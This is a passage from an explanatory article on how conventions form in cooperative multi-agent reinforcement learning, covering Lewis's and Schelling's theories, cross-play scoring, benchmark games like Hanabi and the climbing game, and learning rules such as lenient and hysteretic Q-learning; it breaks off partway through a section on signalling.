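# Convention formation in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, and why standard methods miss shared conventions

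## Conventions, coordination problems and the games used to study them

A convention is a regular way of acting that members of a group follow because the others do, even though another way would also have worked. The standard example is which side of the road people drive on, which is the right in the United States and the left in Britain. Neither side is better in itself, but each driver wants to be on the side that oncoming drivers expect.

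David Hume analysed conventions of this kind in the eighteenth century, and the philosopher David Lewis did so again in 1969 using game theory. Such conventions also arise in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error to act together for a shared score. Nobody tells the programs how to divide the work or what a signal between them should mean, so they form their own conventions. These can be worse than the available alternatives, or incompatible with the conventions of programs that learned the same task separately.

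### Lewis's conventions and Schelling's focal points

Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), built his account on what he called coordination problems. Several people each choose an action, the result depends on all the choices together, their interests mostly coincide, and more than one combination of choices would work. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road face the simplest version. If a safe passage counts as 1 and a collision as 0, the payoffs (the same for both drivers) are these:

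| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First driver keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| First driver keeps right | 0 | 1 |

Both drivers keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria, because a driver who switched sides alone would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0. Lewis required at least two equilibria in which anyone who switches alone does strictly worse and nobody wishes that someone else had acted differently. When all agents share a single score, a switch that hurts one hurts all, so the condition about other people's choices holds automatically.

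On Lewis's first definition, a regularity is a convention when a group repeatedly faces a coordination problem and everyone conforms to the regularity, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. His later definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out in five clauses, adds two conditions. The arrangement must be common knowledge (everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on). There must also be an alternative regularity that everyone would have preferred to conform to if nearly everyone else had. This alternative makes the convention arbitrary, even if the two are not equally good.

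An example from Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, is closer to what learning programs face. The local telephone exchange used to cut off every call after three minutes, and residents got into the habit of having the original caller ring back while the other person waited. The convention could instead have been that the person who received the call rang back, or the older of the two. Because it assigns different actions to different roles, the two people would fail to reconnect if they both did the same thing.

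A convention can start by explicit agreement, but it can also start by chance, so the people of Oberlin did not need to meet to establish theirs. Precedent then sustains it. People repeat what worked last time and expect others to do the same, which gives everyone a reason to continue. Language requires an explanation of this kind, because the first speakers had no language in which to agree on one.

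A trained neural network has no obvious counterpart to the layers of mutual expectation in Lewis's definition of convention, and whether it "prefers" anything is best left aside. But philosophers doubted that a convention depends on expectations and preferences long before anyone applied the definition to software. Tyler Burge, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, imagined an isolated people who believe on religious grounds that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that their language is still conventional, because the arbitrariness lies in the "logic of the situation" and not in what the speakers think. Researchers who study learning agents in effect follow Burge. They drop the mental conditions and treat a convention as a regularity in joint behaviour that solves a coordination problem which other regularities would also have solved.

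People coordinating for the first time have no precedent to follow. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this case in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) by asking people to match a partner's choice without communicating. When he asked his students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York City with nothing arranged, their most common answer was noon at the information booth of Grand Central Terminal. Meeting there has no higher payoff than meeting at any bar, but the station stands out. A solution that people choose because it stands out is called a focal point. Lewis adds that an option could stand out even by being uniquely bad, as long as people notice it and expect each other to notice it.

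Focal points suit learning agents poorly because they depend on a shared background. Someone who has never heard of Grand Central Terminal would not choose it as a meeting place. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) note in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that focal points usually come from labels that mean something to both players because of a common past. Their setting removes these labels, so players can coordinate using only the structure of the game.

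### Three things that are not conventions

The rules of a game determine what happens after an action, regardless of who takes it or why. A convention adds a meaning or a division of labour that the rules leave open. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the card game Hanabi, in which players learn about their own cards only through a partner's hints. When a partner points to a card and says "green", the card must be green, because the rules forbid false hints. If the two players have a convention of naming colours only for cards that are safe to play, the hint also means "play it", but a player who does not know the convention learns only the colour.

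Rules in this sense are stricter than laws, because players in a simulated game normally can't make an illegal move. American police will stop a driver who keeps left, but Lewis thinks driving on the right is still a convention. He would drive on the left if everyone else did, so both equilibria still exist despite the law.

A uniquely best strategy is not a convention. Where interests coincide and only one combination of actions is an equilibrium, Lewis regards the problem as more or less trivial, because everyone who understands the situation can work out what to do and that the others will do the same. A program that learns by trial and error, however, may never find that combination. A convention is still possible when one equilibrium is better than another. In Rousseau's stag hunt, hunters eat well if they all stay with the stag and badly if they all go after rabbits, but anyone who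 stays with the stag alone gets nothing. Lewis counts both habits as conventions. Seumas Miller, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that a rabbit hunter does not care what the other hunter does. This objection does not apply when agents share a score and a mismatch lowers it, because each agent then has a stake in the other's conformity. Some philosophers treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends on how likely a solution is to emerge. That likelihood is hard to estimate for people, but researchers can estimate it for programs by training a few dozen and counting how often each solution appears.

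Explicit messages also depend on conventions. Two people who say "see you at noon by the fountain" have solved their coordination problem by talking, but this works only because they already share a convention, English. Learning agents usually start without a shared language. They may be able to switch on a light or send a symbol, but the signal has no meaning until both sides treat it the same way.

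### Learning agents, joint policies and two kinds of score

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and occasionally receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns its observations so far into a probability for each action. In most current work, a neural network computes these probabilities using many adjustable weights, which start out random. After each episode (one complete game), the training procedure adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward than usual more likely and the others less likely. This process often repeats many millions of times. Q-learning, another family of methods, estimates the total future reward of each action and favours the action with the highest estimate. With either approach, the agent must keep trying actions that look inferior,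 which researchers call exploration, because it learns nothing about actions it never takes. Learning is harder when several agents learn at once, because the value of an action depends on what the agent's partners currently do, and their behaviour is changing too.

The standard model for such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give a full definition. Slightly simplified, it has these parts:

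- n agents and a set of states s, with a probability for each possible starting state;
- for each agent i, a set of actions aⁱ and a set of observations oⁱ, where the observation usually reveals only part of the state;
- a probability P(s′ | s, a) that the joint action a = (a¹, …, aⁿ) leads from state s to state s′;
- one reward r at each step, which depends on the states and the joint action and which all the agents share.

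Agent i chooses its action aⁱ based on its own history τⁱ, the record of what it has seen and done, so its policy is a set of probabilities πⁱ(aⁱ | τⁱ). The joint policy π = (π¹, …, πⁿ) contains one policy per agent, and the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. This product form means that the agents cannot consult each other or toss a common coin during play, so any coordination must come from the policies they already have or from what they observe.

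The expected return J(π) is the average total reward that the team earns with joint policy π:

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where E stands for the average over all the chance involved and γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, gives later rewards less weight if it is below 1.

Suppose now that two laboratories train a two-player team each. Run A yields the policies A¹ and A² for the two seats, and run B yields B¹ and B². The self-play return of run A is J(A¹, A²), the score of partners that trained together. The cross-play return mixes the teams, and averages over the two ways of doing so:

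cross-play(A, B) = ½ [J(A¹, B²) + J(B¹, A²)]

The Oberlin telephone example shows the difference between self-play and cross-play. Suppose a restored call is worth 1 and a failed one 0. In run A, the caller learns to ring back and the other party learns to wait. In run B, the caller waits and the other party rings. Both runs have a self-play return of 1. If A's caller is paired with B's other party, both ring and find the line busy. If B's caller is paired with A's other party, both wait. The call fails in both cases, so the cross-play return is 0. Researchers often pair agents from many runs in this way and arrange the scores in a cross-play matrix, with one row and one column per run and the self-play returns on the diagonal.

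The same disagreement can arise without two laboratories, between two runs of one program that differ only in their seed, the random starting point of training. The term "self-play" refers both to a way of scoring and to a training method in which a team practises with its own members.

### Conventions as sets of compatible policies

Scores for pairs of policies let us define when two agents follow the same convention without referring to expectations. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) calls each joint policy a convention. This definition is convenient but too fine-grained. Two teams of simulated cooks that divide the work identically but walk round a counter on different sides would count as having two conventions, even though the teams could swap members without lowering their scores.

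Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, group such policies together. They consider two-player games in which one policy π can fill either seat, so that J(π, π) is its self-play return and J(π, π′) its score with another policy π′. (A game with distinct seats fits this mould if chance assigns the seats and the policy takes its seat into account.) A system of conventions is then a collection of sets of policies that meets two conditions, with a small margin ε and a larger margin δ:

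- for any π and π′ in the same set, J(π, π′) ≥ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − ε;
- for any π and π′ in different sets, J(π, π′) ≤ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − δ.

Two policies from the same convention get a return together that is close to the lower of their self-play returns, while two from different conventions get at least δ less than the lower one. Two conventions may have the same self-play return, like choosing left or right, or very different ones, like hunting stags or rabbits.

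The definition is hard to apply to a policy that can follow two conventions. In a ten-round driving game, the drivers score one point for each round in which their choices match. Policy L always keeps left and policy R always keeps right. Each scores 10 with itself, and they score 0 together. Policy C keeps left in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It scores 10 with itself, 10 with L, and 9 with R, because C and R mismatch only in the first round.

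With ε = 1 and δ = 5, L and R belong to different conventions, and C, the most accommodating driver, belongs to none. If C shared a convention with L, it would have to score at most 5 with R, but it scores 9. The same argument rules out a convention shared with R. In a convention of its own, C would have to score at most 5 with both L and R. C cannot belong to both conventions either, because the condition for different sets would then apply to C paired with itself and require J(C, C) ≤ J(C, C) − 5. The same contradiction arises for any positive δ, so no policy can belong to two conventions.

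Tighter margins change how policy C is classified, but the new classification is not much better. With ε = 0 and δ = 1, C counts as a left-driver, even though it succeeds in nine out of ten rounds with people who keep right. This happens because compatibility is not transitive: L is compatible with C, and C with R, but L and R crash when paired.

In an October 2026 version, Sriraman and colleagues drop the two margins and let the sets overlap so that an adaptive policy can belong to several. This matches ordinary usage better, as when we say a bilingual person speaks both French and English. But the test is vaguer, because it uses "high" and "low" joint returns in place of ε and δ. The margins still work well for policies that don't adapt, which include most agents trained by plain self-play.

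### The games

Five games recur in this research. In the single-round lever game of Hu and colleagues, two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9, but the players score only if they both pull the same one. The nine 1-point levers have no labels, so nothing in the game distinguishes one from another.

In the cat-and-dog game, from the *Off-Belief Learning* paper by Hu and colleagues, Alice sees a pet that is either a cat or a dog, and Bob, who cannot see it, has to guess which it is. Alice can turn a light bulb on or off without penalty, remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, which reduces the team's reward by 5, or bail out, which ends the game with a reward of 1. If she does not bail out, Bob either guesses, gaining 10 if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or bails out for 0.5. A correct guess therefore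 earns the team 10 after a light signal and 5 after the barrier is removed. The light helps only if Alice and Bob agree on what it means, whereas removing the barrier works without any agreement. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses the same payoffs to test language models.

Hanabi is the large benchmark of the field. Two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards: in every colour three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The players hold their cards facing outwards, so that everyone sees the partners' hands and nobody sees their own. In the two-player game each holds five cards. On a turn a player does one of three things:

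- give a hint, which uses up one of eight shared hint tokens and points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand;
- discard a card, which recovers a token;
- play a card, which succeeds if it is the next one in its colour and otherwise costs one of three lives.

Successfully playing a 5 also recovers a hint token. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25, but under the scoring that Hu and colleagues use, it falls to zero if the team loses all three lives. Once the deck runs out, every player gets one final turn (*The Hanabi Challenge*, 2019). Hints are too scarce to describe every card fully, so good teams use them to convey more than they literally state. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) mentions conventions such as discarding unidentified cards from oldest to newest, so that the partner knows which card will be discarded next.

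Overcooked, a simplified version of a video game, puts two cooks in a small kitchen. They carry onions to a pot, fill a dish with the soup, and deliver it to a serving counter to earn a team reward. Both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so their conventions concern how they divide the work and move around each other, such as who stays by the stove, who fetches, and who gives way in a corridor. Sarkar and colleagues write that an agent whose training partner always brought onions from the right may not react properly to a person who brings them from the left.

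Yokai is a cooperative memory card game. Cards of several colours lie face down, and the team has to gather each colour into one connected group. On each turn, a player looks privately at two cards, moves one card, and prepares or places a hint about colour. The players may not talk. Each player knows different cards, and that knowledge goes out of date as cards move. A move can also serve as a message if a partner interprets it as intended.

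### Two failures

"Coordination" can refer to two problems with conventions. A team may settle on a poor convention during training and miss a better one, or teams from separate training runs may settle on incompatible conventions. Hu and colleagues distinguish the long literature on steering self-play towards better equilibria, which addresses the first problem, from their own problem of playing with partners from outside the training run.

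When agents miss a good convention, their self-play return is low. Suppose a team scores 2 if both hunters stay with the stag, 1 if both catch rabbits, and 0 if their choices differ, and that every training run ends with both catching rabbits. Hunters from different runs then play together as well as hunters from the same run, so cross-play equals self-play. Comparing the two doesn't reveal the problem, which is that every team earns half of what it could. Detecting it requires some knowledge of the best attainable score, which is hard to get in a game as large as Hanabi.

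Incompatible conventions show up as a cross-play return below the self-play return, a difference that researchers also call the convention gap. In the driving game, each run may score a perfect 1 in self-play, but if half the runs keep left and half keep right, about half of all pairs of agents from different runs collide. This failure matters for zero-shot coordination, where separately trained agents must cooperate at their first meeting and their designers agreed beforehand only on a general learning method. It also matters for ad hoc teamwork, where an agent joins partners of unknown design that may never have been prepared to work with strangers.

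Forkel and colleagues showed that whether self-play training produces incompatible conventions in games like Hanabi depends heavily on the entropy coefficient, a setting that rewards a policy for keeping its choices random during training. Researchers had long treated such conventions as the usual result of standard self-play, but with an unusually high coefficient, a standard method reached almost perfect compatibility between separately trained Hanabi agents. Forkel and colleagues also found games in which so high a value leads every run to the same very poor policy, so preventing incompatible conventions can lead agents to settle on a bad one. Conversely, agents can reach the best score through a convention that strangers can't predict. In the lever game, a pair gets the best score by learning to pull one of the nine 1-point levers, but a stranger cannot tell those nine apart and so has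 no way to know which one the pair chose.

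## Why agents that learn together can miss the best convention

Two agents that train together can settle on a convention that earns less than another one open to them, and then stay with it because neither gains by changing alone. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced the standard small example, the climbing game. Two players each choose A, B or C without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the payoff in the cell where their choices meet:

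| | Second player: A | Second player: B | Second player: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First player: B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| First player: C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

(A, A) and (B, B) are both equilibria, so either could serve as a convention, and (A, A) has a payoff 4 points higher. (C, C) is not an equilibrium, because the first player could switch to B and raise the payoff from 5 to 6.

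Anyone who could read the table would choose A, but the agents start without it. Each is an independent learner that observes its own action and the reward, but not its partner's action, and keeps a running estimate of each action's reward.

### How both learners drift away from the 11

At the start of training, a partner picks each action about a third of the time. The first player's three actions then earn these averages:

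- A: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33
- B: (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 = −5.67
- C: (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 = 1.67

The second player's averages, taken down the columns, are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both players therefore come to prefer C, and in Claus and Boutilier's runs the pair first settled on (C, C). Once the second player was reliably choosing C, the first player found that B yields 6 instead of 5. The second player then switched to B as well, because against B it yields 7 and C only 6, and the pair stayed at (B, B).

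To move from B to A, both players would have to happen to try A in the same round. Suppose both have settled on B but choose at random among the three actions in one round out of ten. The partner then plays A in only one round out of thirty, so a player who tries A earns −27.6 on average.

How sure of the partner must a player be before A pays? If the second player chooses the three actions with probabilities p(A), p(B) and p(C), the first player does better with A than with C when

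11 p(A) − 30 p(B) > 5 p(C)

If the partner divides the remaining probability equally between B and C, p(A) has to exceed 0.61 for the first player and 0.65 for the second. Most of the risk comes from B. The first player's threshold rises to 0.73 if the partner might play B but never C, and falls to 0.31 if the partner might play C but never B. A partner choosing uniformly at random plays A with probability 0.33.

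Researchers call this effect relative overgeneralization. An agent prefers a safe action because it does better on average against a partner who is still exploring. Heavy penalties make the effect worse, but it can occur without them. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, give an example with no penalties, a game with payoff rows (10, 0, 0), (0, 5, 6) and (0, 6, 7). The best pair is again (A, A), but against a partner who chooses at random, A averages 3.3, B 3.7 and C 4.3.

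Wei and Luke also note that the effect needs at least three actions per agent. To see why, suppose each agent has two actions and the rows of the payoff table are a, b and c, d, where a is the highest payoff. Random play would mislead both players only if a + b were less than c + d and a + c were less than b + d. Adding the two inequalities gives a < d, which contradicts a being the highest payoff. In a stag hunt with shared payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, hunting stag averages 1 against a random partner, while hunting rabbits averages 0.5. The three-action requirement may be why the problem attracted little attention while researchers tested their methods on very small games.

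Claus and Boutilier also tried agents that observe their partner's actions as well as their own, and so learn the whole payoff table. These agents did little better, because they still weighted each payoff by how often the partner had played the action that leads to it. Claus and Boutilier proved that both kinds of learner almost surely reach some equilibrium if exploration fades in the right way, but not that they reach the best one.

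### Five obstacles

*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) distinguishes five obstacles that can keep independent learners from the best joint behaviour.

One obstacle is choosing among equal optima, which Matignon and colleagues call Pareto-selection. It arises when a game has several best equilibria and agents get a lower reward if they combine actions from different ones. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, both agents receive 10 for (A, A) or (C, C), 2 for (B, B), k if one plays A and the other plays C, and 0 otherwise. When k = 0, Pareto-selection is the only obstacle, and all five methods that Matignon and colleagues tried found an optimum in every trial.

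Agents that keep the same partner can usually learn to coordinate through repetition. In *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, first published in 1996, Boutilier (2013) analysed two agents that must both go left or both go right. Each counts its partner's past choices and plays the best reply to them, or picks at random when the counts are equal. After a mismatch, both switch sides and mismatch again, which evens the counts and gives them another 50% chance of coordinating. The probability that they are still uncoordinated therefore halves every two rounds. When actions sometimes failed and the agents saw only where each ended up, they took longer to agree if their actions were more reliable, because an occasional failure could break the cycle of switching.

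Boutilier also wanted agents to be able to stop deliberating once they had a convention. After each round, both agents rule out any best equilibrium that makes the observed outcome less likely than another best equilibrium does. If both try to go right but accidentally end up on the left, left becomes the convention permanently. The rule uses only what both agents can see, because agents that used private information might fix different conventions and never reconsider. Letting an accident decide is harmless within a team, but a team trained separately may have settled on a different convention.

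An equilibrium is shadowed if the lowest payoff after one agent deviates from it is below the lowest payoff after one agent deviates from some other joint action. In the climbing game, a lone deviation from (A, A) or (B, B) can give the team −30, while the worst lone deviation from (C, C) gives 0, so (C, C) shadows both equilibria. Averaging learners make the mistake called relative overgeneralization in such games, but they can also make it when no equilibrium is shadowed. In Wei and Luke's game without penalties, the worst lone deviation gives 0 from both (A, A) and (C, C), so the survey's definition does not count (A, A) as shadowed, although averaging learners still avoid it.

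Partners also change as they learn, which makes the environment non-stationary from each agent's point of view. For the first player, action B yields −5.67 on average against a random partner, 6 once the partner has settled on C, and 7 once the partner has moved to B. An agent's old experience can therefore become misleading even though the game itself has not changed.

A partner's exploration disturbs learning in a different way, known as the alter-exploration problem. Suppose a pair has reached (A, A) and one agent tries B for a single round. The other receives −30 for playing A. If it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward, this round lowers its estimate of A from 11 to 6.9, and a second such round lowers it to 3.2. The agent should adapt if its partner's policy has changed and ignore a brief experiment, but it receives the same reward in both cases. Such rounds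 become more common with more agents. If each agent explores in 10 percent of rounds, at least one agent explores in 19 percent of rounds when there are two agents, and in 65 percent when there are ten.

Finally, the rewards may be noisy. In one version of the climbing game, (B, B) yields a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, so it still averages 7. An agent that receives 0 for playing B cannot tell whether it was unlucky or its partner chose a different action.

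### Learning less from bad results

In a single-round game, ordinary Q-learning moves the estimate Q(a) of an action a part of the way towards the latest reward r:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α (r − Q(a))

where α is the learning rate. Matignon and colleagues found that two agents using this rule reached (A, A) in 16 percent of trials of the plain climbing game. A well-chosen schedule for reducing exploration can help, but it is hard to find. In the penalty game with k = −100, they multiplied the temperature, a setting that governs how randomly the agents act, by a constant factor after every round. With a factor of 0.9 the agents never found an optimum. They found one in 96.6 percent of trials with 0.997, and in only 73 percent with 0.998.

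The more direct remedies give disappointing results less weight. Lauer and Riedmiller's optimistic rule of 2000, known as distributed Q-learning, ignores them completely:

Q(a) ← max(Q(a), r)

Each agent thus values an action by the best result it has ever produced, as if the partner would always choose the matching action. To break ties between equal optima, an agent keeps its current choice until another action has a strictly higher estimate. Lauer and Riedmiller proved that these agents find an optimal joint policy when rewards and transitions are deterministic. The method fails under noise because an optimistic agent that has once received 14 for B will value B at 14 forever, above the 11 for A.

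Hysteretic Q-learning is a compromise with two learning rates:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α (r − Q(a)) if r ≥ Q(a)

Q(a) ← Q(a) + β (r − Q(a)) if r < Q(a), with β smaller than α

No ratio of the two rates both corrects B's inflated value and lets the agents learn to prefer A against a partner who chooses at random. If both agents have settled on B in the noisy game, their estimate of its value levels off where upward and downward corrections balance, α(14 − Q) = βQ, which gives Q = 14α / (α + β). At the values Matignon and colleagues used, α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, this is 12.7, still above A's maximum payoff of 11. Bringing the estimate below 11 requires a β of more than 27 percent of α. But by the same balancing argument, when partners choose at random, both players can rank A first only if β is below about 14 percent of α. Matignon and colleagues nevertheless saw 82 percent of trials succeed, presumably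 because many pairs reached (A, A) before B's value became inflated.

Lenient learning lets the optimism wear off. In Wei and Luke's version, every action has its own temperature T(a), which starts at 50 and falls by half a percent each time the agent uses the action. The agent always learns from a reward at least as high as its estimate. It learns from a lower one only with probability

1 − exp(−1 / (θ T(a)))

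where θ sets how long the leniency lasts. With θ = 1, the agent takes in 2 percent of bad results at first and 63 percent after about 780 uses of the action. Early failures, which are mostly the fault of an inexperienced partner, leave little trace. Later ones count, so the estimate comes closer to a true average.

Wei and Luke ran each method 10,000 times on three versions of the climbing game with the same average payoffs. These are the numbers of runs that ended at (A, A):

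| Method | Fixed rewards | Only (B, B) noisy | All rewards noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 1,661 | 1,820 | 1,763 |
| Optimistic | 10,000 | 2,821 | 3,874 |
| Hysteretic | 10,000 | 7,454 | 2,558 |
| Lenient | 9,999 | 9,930 | 9,016 |

The lenient learner's lead is real, but the results overstate it. Wei and Luke tuned every method separately for each game, and the θ they chose for the lenient learner ranged from 10 in the noisiest version to 10 million in the one without noise. A designer would need to know how noisy the rewards were to choose θ this way in advance. Part of the learner's success also comes from a separate rule that stops the agent from exploring once its average temperature falls below 2. In a run without this rule, both agents rated A highest after about 2,000 rounds of the noisiest game, but by about round 2,500 their continued exploration had pushed them to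 (C, C).

Optimism can also do harm in tasks that give little reason for it. Matignon and colleagues tested four simulated predators that had to surround a prey. Failed attempts carried no penalty, but the predators had only a coarse view of each other, which made results look random. Plain Q-learners eventually coordinated, but optimistic ones did not.

### Discarding episodes in which the team failed

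In longer games, the choice that matters may come many steps before the reward. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2019) turned the climbing game into a grid world for agents with neural networks. Two firefighters each pick up a piece of equipment, walk to a fire and put it out together. The team's reward is 0.8 for two explosive devices, 0.6 for two extinguishers and 0.4 for two fire blankets, but −1 for an explosive device combined with an extinguisher.

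Their method, NUI-DDQN, sorts episodes by the equipment the agent took and keeps a range of acceptable returns for each kind. The top of the range is the best return so far. The bottom starts at the same value and falls slowly, but only after episodes with returns close to the best. If an episode's return is below the range, or more than one standard deviation below the recent average for that equipment, the agent leaves the episode out of the memory it learns from. Ordinary noise should fall within the range and count towards the average, while the −1 for a mismatch falls outside. Unlike a lenient learner, the agent ignores mismatches throughout training, so a late period of poor coordination does less damage.

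Palmer and colleagues trained 30 pairs per setting. When the agents could not see each other choose equipment and rewards were fixed, lenient agents and the more optimistic hysteretic agents moved towards the explosives. Hysteretic agents with β at 90 percent of α drifted to the blankets, the equivalent of C. Lenient agents struggled when all rewards were noisy, and had limited success when wandering civilians randomly blocked their paths. NUI-DDQN mostly found the explosives in all these conditions, though a couple of runs faltered when all rewards were noisy.

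However, Palmer and colleagues gave NUI-DDQN an advantage by specifying which piece of equipment each episode belonged to. A game like Hanabi has no ready list of the choices that separate one convention from another. The method also assumes that even the worst reward for successful teamwork is better than the penalty for a mismatch.

In a second layout, where the agents could watch each other at the equipment store, more pairs reached the best outcome in most settings, because one agent could wait and match the other's choice. Visible actions can help agents coordinate, but actions whose only use is to carry information are much harder to learn.

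These experiments explain the mechanism, but they are too old to show how often current methods fail in this way. Later researchers have applied the same remedy to policy-gradient methods. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes versions of PPO, the algorithm behind IPPO, that favour higher value estimates so that agents do not become pessimistic about joint actions too early. It criticises most earlier forms of optimism, including unequal learning rates, for lacking a theoretical basis.

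*Certifying cooperation* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that agents tend to take a non-cooperative option whenever one is available. Relative overgeneralization would produce this pattern, but so would a solo route that is easier to learn. The paper also notes that MEAL, which generates Overcooked kitchens, does not certify at any difficulty level that a kitchen requires more than one cook. A good score in such a kitchen therefore does not prove that the agents have learned to cooperate.

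### When a group has to explore together

Two agents in the climbing game can reach (A, A) by chance, but in a larger world, a good convention may bring no benefit until many agents follow it. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, studied such a case with 24 model-free agents, which learn from past rewards without planning ahead. Each agent has its own reward, so this is not a Dec-POMDP, but the agents still need a convention.

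The agents start each episode in a field of 685 berry plants, divided equally among five colours. An agent earns a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. It can change the colour of unripe berries, and it can zap other agents to remove them from the game temporarily. Berries ripen faster the more plants share their colour, and the effect grows steeply. The agents would therefore eat the most berries if all the plants were the same colour, whichever of the five it was.

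An agent that replants a few bushes on its own loses eating time and barely changes how fast berries ripen. Many agents have to plant the same colour at once to find out how much a uniform field is worth. Köster and colleagues call this joint exploration.

Keeping a convention was much easier than creating one. When every episode began with a field of a single colour, agents from four groups with different favourites learned to leave the colour unchanged and ate as much as the field could provide. When episodes began with five colours, even 24 agents with the same favourite stopped planting once the leading colour covered about 58 percent of the plants, because each then did better by eating and leaving the planting to others. This free-rider problem depends on individual rewards. If all agents shared one score, a planter would gain as much from the extra berries as everyone else.

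With four equal groups, the agents also had trouble getting started. They planted over each other's work, zapped each other more often and ate the least. The researchers then varied the size of the largest group. Below a certain size, hardly anyone contributed to the most common colour. Above it, contributions rose quickly, although a large group did not guarantee success. This start-up problem resembles the climbing game more closely, because planting a colour is worthwhile only if enough others are likely to plant it too, much as choosing A is worthwhile only if the partner is likely to choose A.

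Given time, the largest group could still win over others, even without a majority. In a longer run with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4, each group at first planted its own favourite colour. The blue group, and later the yellow group, then began planting red, the largest group's favourite. When four groups of equal size competed and one colour was brighter than the others, that colour spread most, so its brightness served as a focal point for agents with no common culture.

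However, the agents could not change conventions quickly. In one variant, the researchers drew the 24 players for each episode from a pool of 12 networks, so the most common taste varied between episodes. The agents could have identified the most common taste and planted that colour, but they did not learn to do so.

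## Why conventions that carry information through actions are hard to learn

A driver who sees a truck slow down before a junction can infer that something is probably in the way. The truck driver may not mean to communicate, but truck drivers slow down more often when the road is blocked, so the action is informative. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) uses this example to explain how Hanabi players inform each other through ordinary moves. Once an agent can count on its partner to make such inferences, it can choose an action because of what the partner will infer from it.

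Bayes' rule describes the inference. Suppose Alice has seen x, which Bob cannot see, and then takes action a. If Bob knows Alice's policy π, his belief about x becomes

P(x | a) = π(a | x) P(x) / Σ π(a | x′) P(x′)

where the sum runs over everything Alice might have seen. Her action tells Bob something only if she takes it with different probabilities in different situations. Doing nothing can be informative for the same reason, as *The Hanabi Challenge* points out. If Alice always turns on the light for a cat and never for a dog, a dark bulb means "dog".

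### How a free signal can stay unused

In the cat-and-dog game, an untrained Alice turns on the light about equally often for cats and dogs. The light then leaves Bob's belief at 50 percent for each animal. If Bob guesses and is right with probability c, the guess earns on average

10c − 10(1 − c) = 20c − 10

This is 0 when c is one half, and bailing out earns 0.5, so Bob learns to bail out whether the light is on or off. Both settings of the light now earn Alice 0.5, so she has no reason to use them differently for cats and dogs, and Bob therefore has no reason to start paying attention to the light. Once Bob has learned to name a pet that he can see, Alice does best by removing the barrier, for a total of 5. Neither of them can earn more by changing strategy alone, although they could earn 10 by changing together.

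Early training pushes Alice even further away from using the light. While Bob still chooses at random among his three actions, Alice earns an average of 0.17 by using the light, −4.83 by removing the barrier, and 1 by bailing out. She therefore first learns to bail out, which ends the game before Bob gets a turn and gives him no practice.

A small chance bias can break the deadlock. Bob does better by guessing than by bailing out once c exceeds 0.525. If Alice happens to light the bulb for 55 percent of cats and 45 percent of dogs, guessing "cat" when it is lit earns 1 on average, so Bob should start to guess. Alice prefers the light to the barrier only when Bob reads it correctly more than 75 percent of the time. But a network with random starting weights nearly always has some bias of this kind, and training can amplify it. In ten self-play runs by Hu and colleagues in the *Off-Belief Learning*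 paper, the agents did learn to use the light, though the deadlock is easy to escape in a game this small.

Hanabi players have few signals free to carry a convention, because each hint uses up a token and already has a literal meaning. They also have a lot to communicate. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, count 6.2 × 10¹³ possible combinations of hands at the start of a two-player game.

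### How exploration blurs a signal

Even a signal with an established meaning is less informative while the sender is still exploring. Under ε-greedy exploration, a common scheme, the agent takes the action it rates highest (the greedy action) with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε picks one of its |A| actions uniformly at random. The partner then sees a given signal with probability 1 − ε + ε/|A| when that signal is the greedy action, and with probability ε/|A| otherwise.

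Suppose Alice has learned to light the bulb only for cats, but picks one of her four actions at random in 10 percent of games. She then lights the bulb for 92.5 percent of cats and 2.5 percent of dogs. A lit bulb now means "cat" with probability 0.974 instead of 1, which does little harm.

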